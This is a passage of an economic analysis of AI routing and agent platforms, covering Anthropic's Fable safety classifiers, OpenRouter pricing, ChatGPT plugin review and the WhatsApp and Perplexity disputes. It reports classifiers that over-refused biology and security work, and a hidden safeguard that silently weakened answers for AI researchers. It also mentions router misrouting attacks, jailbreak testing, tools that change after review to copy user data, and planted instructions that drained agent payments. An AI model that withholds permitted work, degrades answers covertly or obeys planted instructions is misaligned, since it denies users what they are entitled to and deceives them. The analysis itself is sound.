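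Anthropic at first hid one safeguard, which made Fable's answers less effective when users asked for help building frontier language models. Willison (2026) noted that the original system card said this would "not be visible to the user". A user who got poor code couldn't tell whether Fable had made a mistake or the safeguard had weakened its answer. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, according to Willison. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows that by June 11 Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus.

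Researchers have caused safety routers to misroute requests, and one such finding, reported by researchers at Amazon, led to Fable's suspension three days after its launch. When the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1. The government had to deal with only one company, as it did when ICEBlock was removed from the App Store.

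Anthropic later found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers. Even if the router had sent those requests to Opus 4.8 as intended, the researchers could have got the same results. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

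### How often Fable redirects, wrongly redirects and misses

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable redirected requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure doesn't measure how many answers came from Opus. If every session had ten requests and 5 percent of sessions were affected, the share of requests redirected would be between 0.5 percent (one per affected session) and 5 percent (all ten). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays with Opus after a switch unless the user changes it back, so one early flag can affect every later answer.

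The rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects results from independent testers. Fable fell back to Opus on about 8 percent of the tasks in a general index from the company Artificial Analysis, and refused about 35 percent of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity, so a biologist paying for Fable may mostly get Opus. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93 percent when Vals AI let Opus answer the questions Fable refused, and 56 percent when it counted refusals as failures.

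Anthropic's August update is the best evidence of how many redirections were unnecessary. The company had launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. It then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology redirections by about 85 percent in its tests. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research requests, which could serve both medicine and weapons. If so, most of the earlier biology redirections did not prevent harm. The cybersecurity classifier was also very broad at launch. An IBM security researcher quoted by SC Media complained that Fable wouldn't even read a blog post that touched on cybersecurity.

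Misses are harder to count, because a company may never learn about a harmful request that its classifier overlooked. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's own collection of harmful hacking requests, but that is little evidence of how they would handle methods that nobody has thought of yet.

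Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but still more than Opus 5 does. This is partly because it now lets anyone search source code for security flaws, which mostly helps defenders, though it still blocks such searches in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 sends risky biology requests to Opus 5 and offensive hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Less powerful models now redirect requests too. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 sends dual-use biology requests to Opus 5, and that both models may send hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the public still gets Fable with cybersecurity and biology safeguards and that approved organisations can still apply for Mythos.

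Anthropic tells users more than OpenAI did in 2025. A notice explains each switch, and a label shows which model answered. The notice matters because the classifiers also check files, search results and saved memories, so something the user never typed can cause a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, but the conversation then pauses when a classifier flags something, and Fable still does not answer. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the testers had to search separate log entries to find which tasks Opus had done.

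When a request to Fable is blocked, developers using Anthropic's API get a refusal and a reason, and the request goes to Opus only if they have set that up. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, including those stopped by the biology classifier. It does this to make coordinated attacks more expensive, but it also charges researchers whose harmless questions trigger the classifier.

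### How OpenRouter's price rule divides business

OpenRouter connects developers to models run by many outside providers. Several providers often offer the same model, so after a developer picks a model, OpenRouter still has to decide which provider will run it. A developer can also let OpenRouter choose the model.

By default, OpenRouter first looks for providers without significant outages in the last 30 seconds. It then considers the cheapest of these and picks one at random, with chances weighted by the inverse square of the price. The others serve as backups. OpenRouter's documentation gave the same rule in February 2025, and a guide from OpenRouter stored in June 2026 still describes it. If provider *i* charges *p*ᵢ, its share of requests is

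share of *i* = (1/*p*ᵢ²) / (1/*p*₁² + … + 1/*p*ₙ²)

Suppose three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Their weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/9, so the first gets about 73 percent of requests, the second 18 percent and the third 8 percent. If the $2 provider has just had an outage, it becomes a backup, and the other two split the requests 90 to 10.

The exponent of 2 is OpenRouter's choice, and other values would give very different shares:

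| Rule | $1 provider | $2 provider | $3 provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore price | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse of price | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| Inverse square (OpenRouter's default) | 73% | 18% | 8% |
| Inverse cube | 86% | 11% | 3% |
| Always the cheapest | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If OpenRouter changed the exponent from 2 to 3, the $3 provider would lose about three-fifths of its requests without having changed its price or service.

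The exponent also determines whether providers have a reason to cut prices. Suppose the $2 provider cuts its price to $1.50. Under the inverse square rule, its share rises from 18 to 29 percent, and it earns an average of 43 cents, up from 37, for every million tokens that OpenRouter's customers use. The cut raises its profit if running the model costs it less than 60 cents per million tokens it serves. If OpenRouter used the simple inverse of the price, the same cut would raise the provider's share from 27 to 33 percent but lower its revenue from 55 to 50 cents, so it would do better to keep its price at $2.

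This rule is much harder to game with words than a ranking based on descriptions, because a provider that lowers its price to gain business has to accept less money per token. However, the rule does not measure the quality of the answers. A provider could cut its costs by running a model at lower precision, charge less, and gain requests until developers noticed that the answers were worse.

### What changes when others own the models

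OpenAI saves money when it moves a subscriber to a smaller model. A router that doesn't own the models doesn't save money this way, though it could favour providers that pay it higher fees. Developers can partly guard against this by setting OpenRouter to exclude certain providers or try them in a fixed order, as described in Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent. Nous Research's own gateway, Nous Portal, doesn't accept these preferences and chooses the provider itself.

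A developer who dislikes either router's choices can usually buy access from the provider directly. This limits the router's power over customers who pay attention, but many developers may never change the default, like the inattentive search users in the study by Allcott and colleagues. Developers with large bills have more reason to check the router's choices.

Direct access also makes an independent router a weak place to enforce safety. If OpenRouter refused a dangerous request, the sender could take it straight to the provider. Fable's users can't avoid Anthropic's classifiers by changing routers, because they also apply when people use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had similar control in 2025, when its safety router could override a ChatGPT subscriber's choice of GPT-4o.

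Neither company can control what people do with other companies' models. When Fable refuses an API request, a developer's software can send the request to Opus, as Anthropic suggests, or to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. This would have made no difference for the flaws in the Amazon report, because many models could find them. Anthropic's safeguards can prevent harm from exploits that only the strongest models can write, but only until someone else offers an equally capable model without those safeguards.

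## ChatGPT as a store for apps and agents

OpenAI's model router chooses among OpenAI's own models, but ChatGPT also passes requests to other companies' services. Users can browse Zillow's home listings or have Canva turn an outline into slides without leaving the conversation. OpenAI decides which of these services to list and which ones ChatGPT recommends, and it sells products that compete with some of them.

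### Four versions of the store

OpenAI announced its first plugins in March 2023. They let ChatGPT look up restaurants on OpenTable or fetch data from other services. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT plugins*, thought they could "obsolete—or launch—a thousand startups". OpenAI later retired plugins in favour of GPTs, according to *ChatGPT Plugin Review*, so developers whose plugins had passed review had to build something else. GPTs are versions of ChatGPT customised with instructions and files. People could publish and find them in the GPT Store, which opened in January 2024.

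The third version, "apps," came in October 2025. An app connected ChatGPT to a company's own service and could display maps or playlists in the conversation. OpenAI started with seven partners, including Booking.com, Expedia and Spotify. Its *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) said developers could reach more than 800 million people. OpenAI built the development kit on the Model Context Protocol and released it as open source, so an app could also run in any other assistant that adopted the standard. On December 17, OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced that any developer could submit an app for review and that ChatGPT now had an app directory.

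OpenAI has gone back to the name "plugin" for a package that can contain apps, skills or both. At its developer conference on September 29, 2026, it introduced plugin extensions, full applications that run inside ChatGPT and have their own place in its sidebar. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) lists these extensions alongside a directory and automatic recommendations during conversations. OpenAI had tested such recommendations since 2025. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) tells developers they can launch products to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". That is how many people OpenAI could show a plugin to, but far fewer may use one.

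OpenAI also opened a Marketplace for businesses, with 32 partners at launch, according to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026). Large customers often commit to spending a set amount with OpenAI, and eligible ones can now use part of that commitment to buy partners' software. This can favor partners' products. A firm that has committed $100,000 but expects to use only $80,000 can spend the remaining $20,000 on a partner's product at no extra cost, while it would have to pay extra for a slightly better product from outside the Marketplace.

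The conference's main product was Dots, personal agents that keep working on their own cloud computers when the user is away. 張 (2026) reports in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* that they can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins. A user chatting with ChatGPT can see which app it suggests and decline, but a user who has left a Dot to book a trip may learn which service it used only afterwards.

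### How OpenAI reviews a plugin

A developer proves its identity, as an individual or a business, and then uploads the plugin. Automated checks cover the plugin's description and skills. If the plugin uses an outside server, the developer has to prove control of the server's domain before OpenAI scans the server's tools. The developer also submits five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it should refuse or do nothing, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. A notes plugin might have to find notes about a product launch and refuse to transfer $100 to another account. The developer also supplies a video and a demonstration account for the reviewers.

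Developers label each tool to show whether it only reads data, whether it can do something irreversible, and whether it reaches the public internet. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels after approval. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists permission settings that range from asking the user every time to allowing all actions. If a user allows reading without confirmation and a developer has mislabelled an email-sending tool as read-only, ChatGPT might send an email without asking. Checking that labels match behaviour is therefore one of the more useful parts of the review, and OpenAI lists mismatches among the common reasons for rejection.

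OpenAI scans published servers daily. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks, and if a developer changes a tool's description, ChatGPT uses the old description until the new one passes. But OpenAI stores only the description, while the tool runs on the developer's server. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* acknowledges that changes to the server take effect before a scan can find them. A tool that searches a user's notes could start copying them to a third party while its description stayed the same. The security firm that changed the online content behind an approved skill exploited the same kind of gap.

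OpenAI is still better placed than ClawHub to deal with this, because ChatGPT makes every call to a plugin's server. OpenAI can see what ChatGPT sends and receives, but not what the server does with the data. It can also cut off a plugin for everyone, whereas ClawHub could only stop new downloads of a skill and leave existing copies in place. Users can disconnect an app, which ends its access immediately. Neither step recovers what the app has already received, which may include relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has turned on ChatGPT's memory, facts from earlier conversations.

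The same power leaves developers with little protection. OpenAI reserves the right to remove any plugin at any time, for any reason and without notice. A developer can appeal by replying to an email. The rules for developers give no figures for how many submissions OpenAI rejects, how many plugins it has removed, how long harmful ones stayed available or how many appeals succeeded. Apple's and Google's rejection counts are hard to interpret, but without such counts OpenAI's review is even harder to judge.

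### What developers may write about their plugins

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban much of the text that worked in the experiments on tool choice. A description may not compare a plugin with other products, disparage alternatives, make unverifiable claims, or mention prices or discounts. The guidelines also ban tool names such as "best" or "pick_me" and any text that tells the model to prefer one plugin or to use it more broadly than its purpose justifies. These bans cover the invented endorsements that Sneh and colleagues tested and the false claims in Guo and colleagues' study that rivals were obsolete.

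Enforcing the rules is harder because persuasive text can look ordinary, and the detectors that Dai and colleagues tested missed nearly all of the attack descriptions. OpenAI has information those detectors lacked, since it knows who the developer is and can compare what a plugin promises with how satisfied its users are. A developer with a business to lose also has more reason to obey than an anonymous attacker. It is unknown whether this is enough, because no one has published a test of how much a rewritten description can gain in ChatGPT's real directory.

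OpenAI also bars plugins from telling the model to call other plugins, and from hiding many operations behind one general-purpose tool that looks them up as needed. It rejects plugins that mainly pass requests through to other companies' services without authorisation. These rules make sense for safety, because a reviewer can't check operations that appear only after approval. But they also make it hard for a rival router to operate inside ChatGPT, since a plugin that searched thousands of outside agents and chose one would probably break them.

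### Which plugins ChatGPT suggests

An approved plugin is listed in the directory but doesn't automatically appear on its main pages. Users can find a newly published plugin through a direct link or by searching for its name, which helps only if they have already heard of it. OpenAI chooses which plugins get "enhanced distribution", meaning a place on the main pages or suggestions from ChatGPT during conversations. It looks for plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction". Few plugins get enhanced distribution when they are published, and developers can't request it.

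OpenAI has not published a formula for ChatGPT's suggestions, but in December 2025 it said its experiments with them used the context of the conversation, patterns of app use and the user's preferences as signals. Patterns of use are harder to fake than a description, but they favour plugins that already have users. If ChatGPT suggests only one of two equally good travel plugins, that plugin gets more use, which then counts in favour of suggesting it again. The other has to bring in its own customers, which is easier for Expedia than for a start-up.

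OpenAI's rules for developers don't mention paid placement. Because developers can't request promotion, OpenAI could hardly auction placements openly under the present rules, but it could still privately agree on a placement with a partner. Plugins may not carry advertisements. 張, citing TechCrunch, notes that in September OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing scheme like those of the app stores. So the directory offers no obvious sign that OpenAI earns more from one plugin than from another, though an outsider couldn't easily detect a private arrangement.

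OpenAI can also favour a company by giving it features that others lack. It has offered Instant Checkout, which lets people buy without leaving ChatGPT, only to selected marketplaces. Other sellers must send customers to their own websites to pay. Even if both appear equally often, sellers with Instant Checkout will probably complete more sales because buying from them takes fewer steps. Google's shopping box gave Google's own service a similar advantage.

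OpenAI is stricter than Apple about digital sales. Apple takes a commission on them, while OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell digital goods or subscriptions, though it said in 2025 that it was exploring the idea. OpenAI also forbids surcharges for customers who come through ChatGPT. That costs developers little now but would matter if OpenAI introduced a commission. Suppose a developer sells a $10 product, makes a tenth of its sales through ChatGPT and pays OpenAI 20 percent of those. It can't charge ChatGPT's users $2 more, so it must either accept a lower profit or raise the price for everyone by about 20 cents, in which case customers who buy elsewhere would pay most of the commission.

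### How a margin can change the choice

A router that earns different amounts from different agents has a reason to steer users towards the more profitable ones. Suppose it gives each agent a score equal to the value *V* that the user gets plus *w* times the margin *m* that the router earns:

score = *V* + *wm*

Agent A offers the user a value of 10 and the router a margin of 1. Agent B offers a value of 8 and a margin of 4. A scores 10 + *w* and B scores 8 + 4*w*, so B wins when

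8 + 4*w* > 10 + *w*, or *w* > 2/3

The user then loses 2 and the router earns 3 more. A router that gave equal weight to its own income and the user's benefit (*w* = 1) would choose B, and its operator could defend the choice by pointing out that the two together gain 1. The user would still be worse off unless the router passed on at least 2 of the extra 3, for example through a cheaper subscription.

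For any two agents, B wins when *w* exceeds the difference in value divided by the difference in margin. Steering is therefore easiest between agents of nearly equal quality. If B's value were 9.9, it would win with any *w* above about 0.03. The user would lose only 0.1 and would probably never notice, but A's developer would lose every request the two compete for. User complaints are a weak check on such steering because most of the harm falls on suppliers.

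Competition limits *w* if users leave when they get worse answers. Suppose the router will earn another 200 in profit from a user who stays. Steering that user to B brings in 3 immediately, so it is profitable only if it raises the chance that the user leaves by less than 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points. Receiving a value of 8 instead of 10 on one request may well raise that chance by less, especially if the user never learns that A existed. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, even many bad searches in a row drove away few of the Bing users.

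### Absorbing or demoting suppliers

An open protocol guarantees that a supplier can connect to an assistant, but not that the assistant will send it any requests. The assistant's owner can rank the supplier lower. It can also track which outside services people use most and build its own version into the assistant, with no plugin needed. A supplier may therefore lose its customers even if it complies with every technical standard.

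OpenAI's September launch included an example of the second practice. Alongside the plugin extensions, OpenAI introduced Space, where people and Dots share files, and its own applications for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Shipper, who tested them, says OpenAI means them to replace tools such as Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Google Drive is among the services people connect to ChatGPT, and Notion, with which OpenAI now competes more closely, was one of 16 partners that began accepting ChatGPT subscribers' allowances the same day.

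Shipper also found that a Dot's edits appeared very slowly when it worked in Google Docs through a browser, but without that lag in OpenAI's own documents. Users benefit from the faster editing, so a regulator could hardly treat it as misconduct in itself. However, outside developers can match that speed only as far as OpenAI's interface for plugin extensions allows.

The *Plugin guidelines* could make absorption more damaging. They require plugins to do something OpenAI's products don't already do, and they cover listed plugins as well as new ones. A plugin that makes slides could satisfy the rule in August and fail it in October because OpenAI had since released its own slide maker. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has removed a plugin for this reason, and Adobe and Figma, which both sell design software, joined its Marketplace at launch. The rule may exist mainly to keep out trivial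 plugins.

Absorption threatens some suppliers much more than others. A general model can increasingly summarise meetings or format spreadsheets without a plugin, but a better model doesn't give OpenAI Zillow's listings or Spotify's licensed music. Companies like these still risk demotion, because ChatGPT can send a request for a flat to any other property site that has a plugin.

### When foreclosure pays

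Foreclosure means that a company denies a competitor something it needs, or supplies it on worse terms, in order to win its customers. The owner of an AI model may be able to do this because many independent agents run on models from companies that also sell agents. Whether it pays depends on how many customers switch. If the owner earns *u* on each customer of an independent agent by selling it access to the model, earns *M* on each customer of its own agent, and a fraction *d* of the independent agent's customers would move to its own, then cutting off access pays when

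*dM* > *u*

Suppose an independent agent has 1,000 customers, *u* is $2 and *M* is $10. Cutting the agent off costs the model's owner $2,000. If 300 of those customers move to the owner's agent, the owner gains $3,000, for a net gain of $1,000. The owner breaks even if 200 customers, or 20 percent, move.

Competition between models is a strong defence. If the independent agent can switch to another company's model and keep 90 percent of its customers, at most 100 can move to the first company's agent. The first company gains no more than $1,000 and still loses $2,000. Several companies now sell capable models, so an outright refusal to supply will often lose money. The defence is weaker if one model is clearly ahead, or if its owner reserves the newest model for its own agents for a few months and sells everyone else the previous one. In the second case, the owner keeps collecting *u* while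 its competitors' products fall behind, so even a small shift in customers can make the delay worthwhile.

The formula also applies to an assistant that controls access to users. Here *u* is what the assistant's owner earns when a customer uses an outside plugin, and *M* is what it earns when the customer uses the owner's version. OpenAI has announced no commission on plugins, so *u* may be close to zero, in which case OpenAI would lose almost nothing directly by demoting one. A commission would give OpenAI a reason to keep sending customers to outside suppliers, but also a reason to prefer the suppliers that pay most. For now, OpenAI's main reason not to demote plugins is that ChatGPT would attract fewer subscribers without good ones. This reason is much stronger for the best-known plugins than for a note-taking tool with many close substitutes.

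### How easily users and suppliers can leave

Developers can offer the same plugin in several assistants with fairly little work. The kit from 2025 is open source, and OpenAI's *Submit plugins* links to a guide for adapting plugins built for Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI has an interest in making adaptation easy because it brings in suppliers from a competitor, but it also helps developers avoid depending on ChatGPT alone.

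That helps suppliers less than it seems if each user relies on one assistant. Suppose two assistants have half the market each, and a hotel chain has a plugin in both. If one assistant demotes the plugin, the chain can't make up the loss through the other, because that assistant's users are different people and the chain already serves them. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. The assistants may compete fiercely for users through low prices and good answers and still treat suppliers badly, because each controls the only route to its own users.

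Users can compare assistants by asking two of them the same question. This works well for a single question, such as which hotel to book, and could expose steering if enough people did it, but it works poorly for an agent that has learned a person's habits over months. Shipper used a Dot that filtered email and Slack messages and noticed when a new flight clashed with a meeting request. Shipper found it habit-forming, but advised heavy users of a competing agent, such as Meta's Muse or Grok Bots, that switching is probably not worthwhile unless they also use ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding agent Codex a lot. The product was less than a day old and had many faults, which may partly explain that advice, but users who switch will still have to teach the new agent after those faults are fixed.

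Letting subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in partners' products also makes it harder to leave ChatGPT. Someone who cancels would have to pay separately for AI use in each of those products. The arrangement saves subscribers money, so many will welcome it, but it also means they will put up with more steering.

### Apple's control of the iPhone

OpenAI needs Apple's approval for its iPhone app, just as plugin developers need OpenAI's. Apple can't block a single plugin by revoking its code signature, because plugins run on their developers' servers. It would have to either persuade OpenAI to remove the plugin or act against the whole ChatGPT app. Even then, people could still open ChatGPT in a browser, so Apple has less power over OpenAI than over a developer whose product exists only as an iPhone app. But Apple's payment rules would apply to digital goods sold inside the ChatGPT app.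 That may be one reason OpenAI doesn't let plugins sell them, although OpenAI gives no explanation.

Apple may also become a direct competitor. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on December 6, 2026 that Apple had discussed an App Store for AI agents. *Apple Considers Dedicated App Store for Agentic AI* (Cross, 2026) describes one idea, in which installing an iPhone app would also install its developer's agent, and Siri could then call on that agent. Apple has not announced such a store. Gurman thinks the idea is too cautious and that Apple is stuck in old ways of thinking about software, according to *Apple Weighs an App Store for AI Agents* (MacRumors, 2026).

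The idea would suit Apple's existing business, because developers already submit their apps for review and Apple could check and remove agents through the same process. Millions of people would have a large set of agents on their phones without having searched for any. A hotel chain with an iPhone app could reach customers through Siri even if ChatGPT never suggested its plugin, which would weaken OpenAI's hold over suppliers. However, Apple would then choose among agents on a device where it also decides what ChatGPT may do, and Siri would keep inattentive users because it is the default, as a default search engine does.

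OpenAI and Apple are already in dispute over an earlier partnership. 張 relays a report that OpenAI had expected the deal to bring in billions of dollars a year in subscriptions and was disappointed. According to the report, OpenAI hired an outside law firm to consider its options against Apple, including a formal notice of breach of contract.

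## WhatsApp and Amazon: platforms that shut out outside agents

OpenAI decides which outside services ChatGPT may use, but ChatGPT also depends on access to platforms that other companies control. In January 2026 Meta barred ChatGPT and every other general-purpose assistant except its own from WhatsApp. Amazon had already sued the AI search company Perplexity over an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. European regulators have ordered Meta to let its rivals back in for now, and an American appeals court has lifted a temporary ban on Perplexity's agent.

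### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Companies can connect their software to WhatsApp through a business interface to exchange messages with customers. AI companies used the same interface to offer assistants such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Luzia, which people could message like any other contact. In March 2025 Meta built its own assistant, Meta AI, into the app.

That October, Meta announced new terms for the business interface, effective January 15, 2026. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* quotes the terms, which ban AI providers whose technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. A shop could still use a language model to answer its customers, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT through the interface.

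Meta said it had designed the interface for companies to talk to their customers, not to distribute assistants, according to Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants*. It also told Reuters, in *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025), that chatbots strained systems it had not built for them. The strain is plausible, because people probably exchange far more messages with an assistant than with an airline. But the ban applied regardless of traffic, so a start-up's assistant with a few hundred users had to go, while a retailer's chatbot could stay however many messages it sent. A limit on messages would have dealt with the strain more directly.

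### From a ban to a fee to an order

The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for giving Meta AI more prominence in WhatsApp than competing services. In November it added the new terms to the case, and on December 24 it ordered Meta to suspend them, according to its *A576* (2025). The European Commission opened its own investigation in December. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to impose similar measures in the rest of the European Economic Area, according to its *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures to reverse exclusion* (2026).

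On March 4 Meta let rival assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

A charge per message can work as a ban. Suppose an assistant earns 50 cents a month from each WhatsApp user and sends each of them 200 messages. Any charge above a quarter of a cent per message would cost more than the user brings in. A hotel that sends five messages about a €200 booking could easily afford 10 cents for each. Meta AI's rivals would also be paying a competitor, while anything Meta AI paid would stay within Meta.

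On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, 2025. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains that such an order requires only an apparent breach of the law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. The Commission had last used this power in 2019. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), Ribera argued that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January.

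Meta objects that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay. This complaint has become stronger because on October 1, 2026, Meta resumed charging all businesses for service messages, which include ordinary replies to customers (Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, 2026). The order makes the same messages free for assistants, which protects start-ups but treats OpenAI the same way.

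Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on October 20. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Meta has some reason for hope, because the court suspended a 2001 interim order against the company IMS Health within months. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, which mentions that case, noted after the five-day deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had complied.

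### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity's agent is part of the Comet web browser and works on Amazon's ordinary pages while the customer is signed in. It can compare products and place an order as the customer would, so Perplexity doesn't need a business interface or a listing.

The dispute became public in November 2025. Amazon complained that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same permissions as the customer and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep looking at its advertisements.

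Disclosure determines who controls the agent's access. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could limit its speed or monitor it for fraud, but could also block it with a few lines of code. Perplexity therefore has a commercial reason to make its agent look like a person. There is also a security risk, because an agent in a signed-in account can usually make purchases with a stored card. In the Magentic Marketplace experiments, sellers who planted instructions often received every payment from some of the weaker models.

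A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that blocked Perplexity's AI shopping agent while the lawsuit continued. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted it. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, it is the user who accesses the site, not Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the judges as adding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

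Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The lawsuit was not over, because the judges had decided only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify a ban while the case continued. They also did not order Amazon to make its site work for Comet.

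### The delegation rights model

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a limited right for people to have an agent act for them in their own accounts. The user must be able to withdraw this permission at any time. The agent acts in the user's name, may do only what the user could already do, and gets no claim of its own on the platform. The right wouldn't cover collecting data in bulk or getting around security checks.

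A platform may have good reasons to restrict even an agent like this. Automated use can overload its systems, hide the signals it uses to detect fraud, or expose other people's information. But a ban can also protect the platform's income by keeping out a new intermediary between it and its customers. Because the same rule can serve both purposes, Zhang and Xu ask how each way of allocating control affects what the parties invest.

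Their model has a user, an agent provider and a platform, who bargain over the value that automation creates. Each gets its Shapley value, which is the average of what it adds over every order in which the three could join. In a simplified version, let *S* be the value when all three cooperate, and *D* the value that the user and the agent can still create if the platform refuses to cooperate. If no other pair can create anything, then

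share of the user = share of the agent provider = *S*/3 + *D*/6

share of the platform = *S*/3 − *D*/3

With *S* = 90, the shares depend on whether the platform can block the agent:

| Who controls delegation | *D* | User | Agent provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| User | 60 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Suppose the agent provider could spend 12 on adapting its agent to the platform, which would raise *S* by 30 and, if the user controls delegation, *D* by 20. If the platform can block the agent, the provider would receive only 10 from the investment, less than it spends, so it doesn't invest, even though the parties together would be better off by 18 after costs. If the user has control, the provider receives 13.3 and invests. Economists call the first outcome hold-up, where people invest too little because someone else can take part of the return afterwards.

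Under user control, a provider may lack a financial reason to add safeguards that prevent more harm than they cost. If a safeguard costs the provider 5 and prevents 12 of harm, but only 3 of that harm would fall on the provider, the provider loses money by adding it. Zhang and Xu therefore favour "certified delegation", which gives protected access to any agent that proves it has the user's permission, keeps records that others can audit, respects traffic limits, collects little data and meets security standards. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, though it may refuse any other agent.

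In their simulations, this compromise reduces losses, but the parameter values were chosen for illustration, so the results don't show that certification would work in practice. Someone has to set the standard and test agents against it. If the platform does, it can set requirements that only its own agent meets, and if the tests are expensive, only large companies will pass. The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills on ClawHub, which suggests that testing will also be difficult.

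### The model applied to both disputes

Comet fits the definition well. The customer already has an Amazon account, the agent does what the customer could do by hand, and the customer can stop using it. Zhang and Xu use the dispute as an example of automation that can save shoppers a lot of searching. Amazon's concerns about fraud and traffic would justify requiring Comet to identify itself, keep records and work at a reasonable pace, but not refusing an agent that did all of this.

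Zhang and Xu also count disruption to advertising among a platform's legitimate concerns, which is harder to accept as a reason for a ban. In the ACES experiments, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, so Amazon could lose advertising income as customers switch to agents. This would hurt Amazon and its advertisers, but customers may be getting better products. An agent could also send customers to another shop. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is closer to user control than to certified delegation, because it depends on who accesses the site and not on whether the agent has passed a safety test.

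The WhatsApp assistants don't fit the definition, because they never operated inside anyone's account. OpenAI was offering its own service through Meta's business interface, which Zhang and Xu treat as an ordinary case of a company seeking access to a platform. Their distinction between safety and self-protection is still useful here, and it counts against Meta. An assistant that people message as a contact receives what they send it, as a shop does, and doesn't need to read their other chats. The remaining safety concern is the strain on Meta's systems, which a limit on traffic could address. A ban that depends on what a company sells and leaves only Meta's own assistant looks much more like protection from competitors than a safety measure.

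An agent that read and answered a person's WhatsApp messages would be a harder case, because the person's friends would not have agreed to share their messages with it and might not know whether they were talking to a machine. Zhang and Xu use the example of the dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. Zhang and Xu think platforms should have more control over agents in messaging than in shopping, since much of the risk falls on people who never chose the agent.

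### How far competition law reaches

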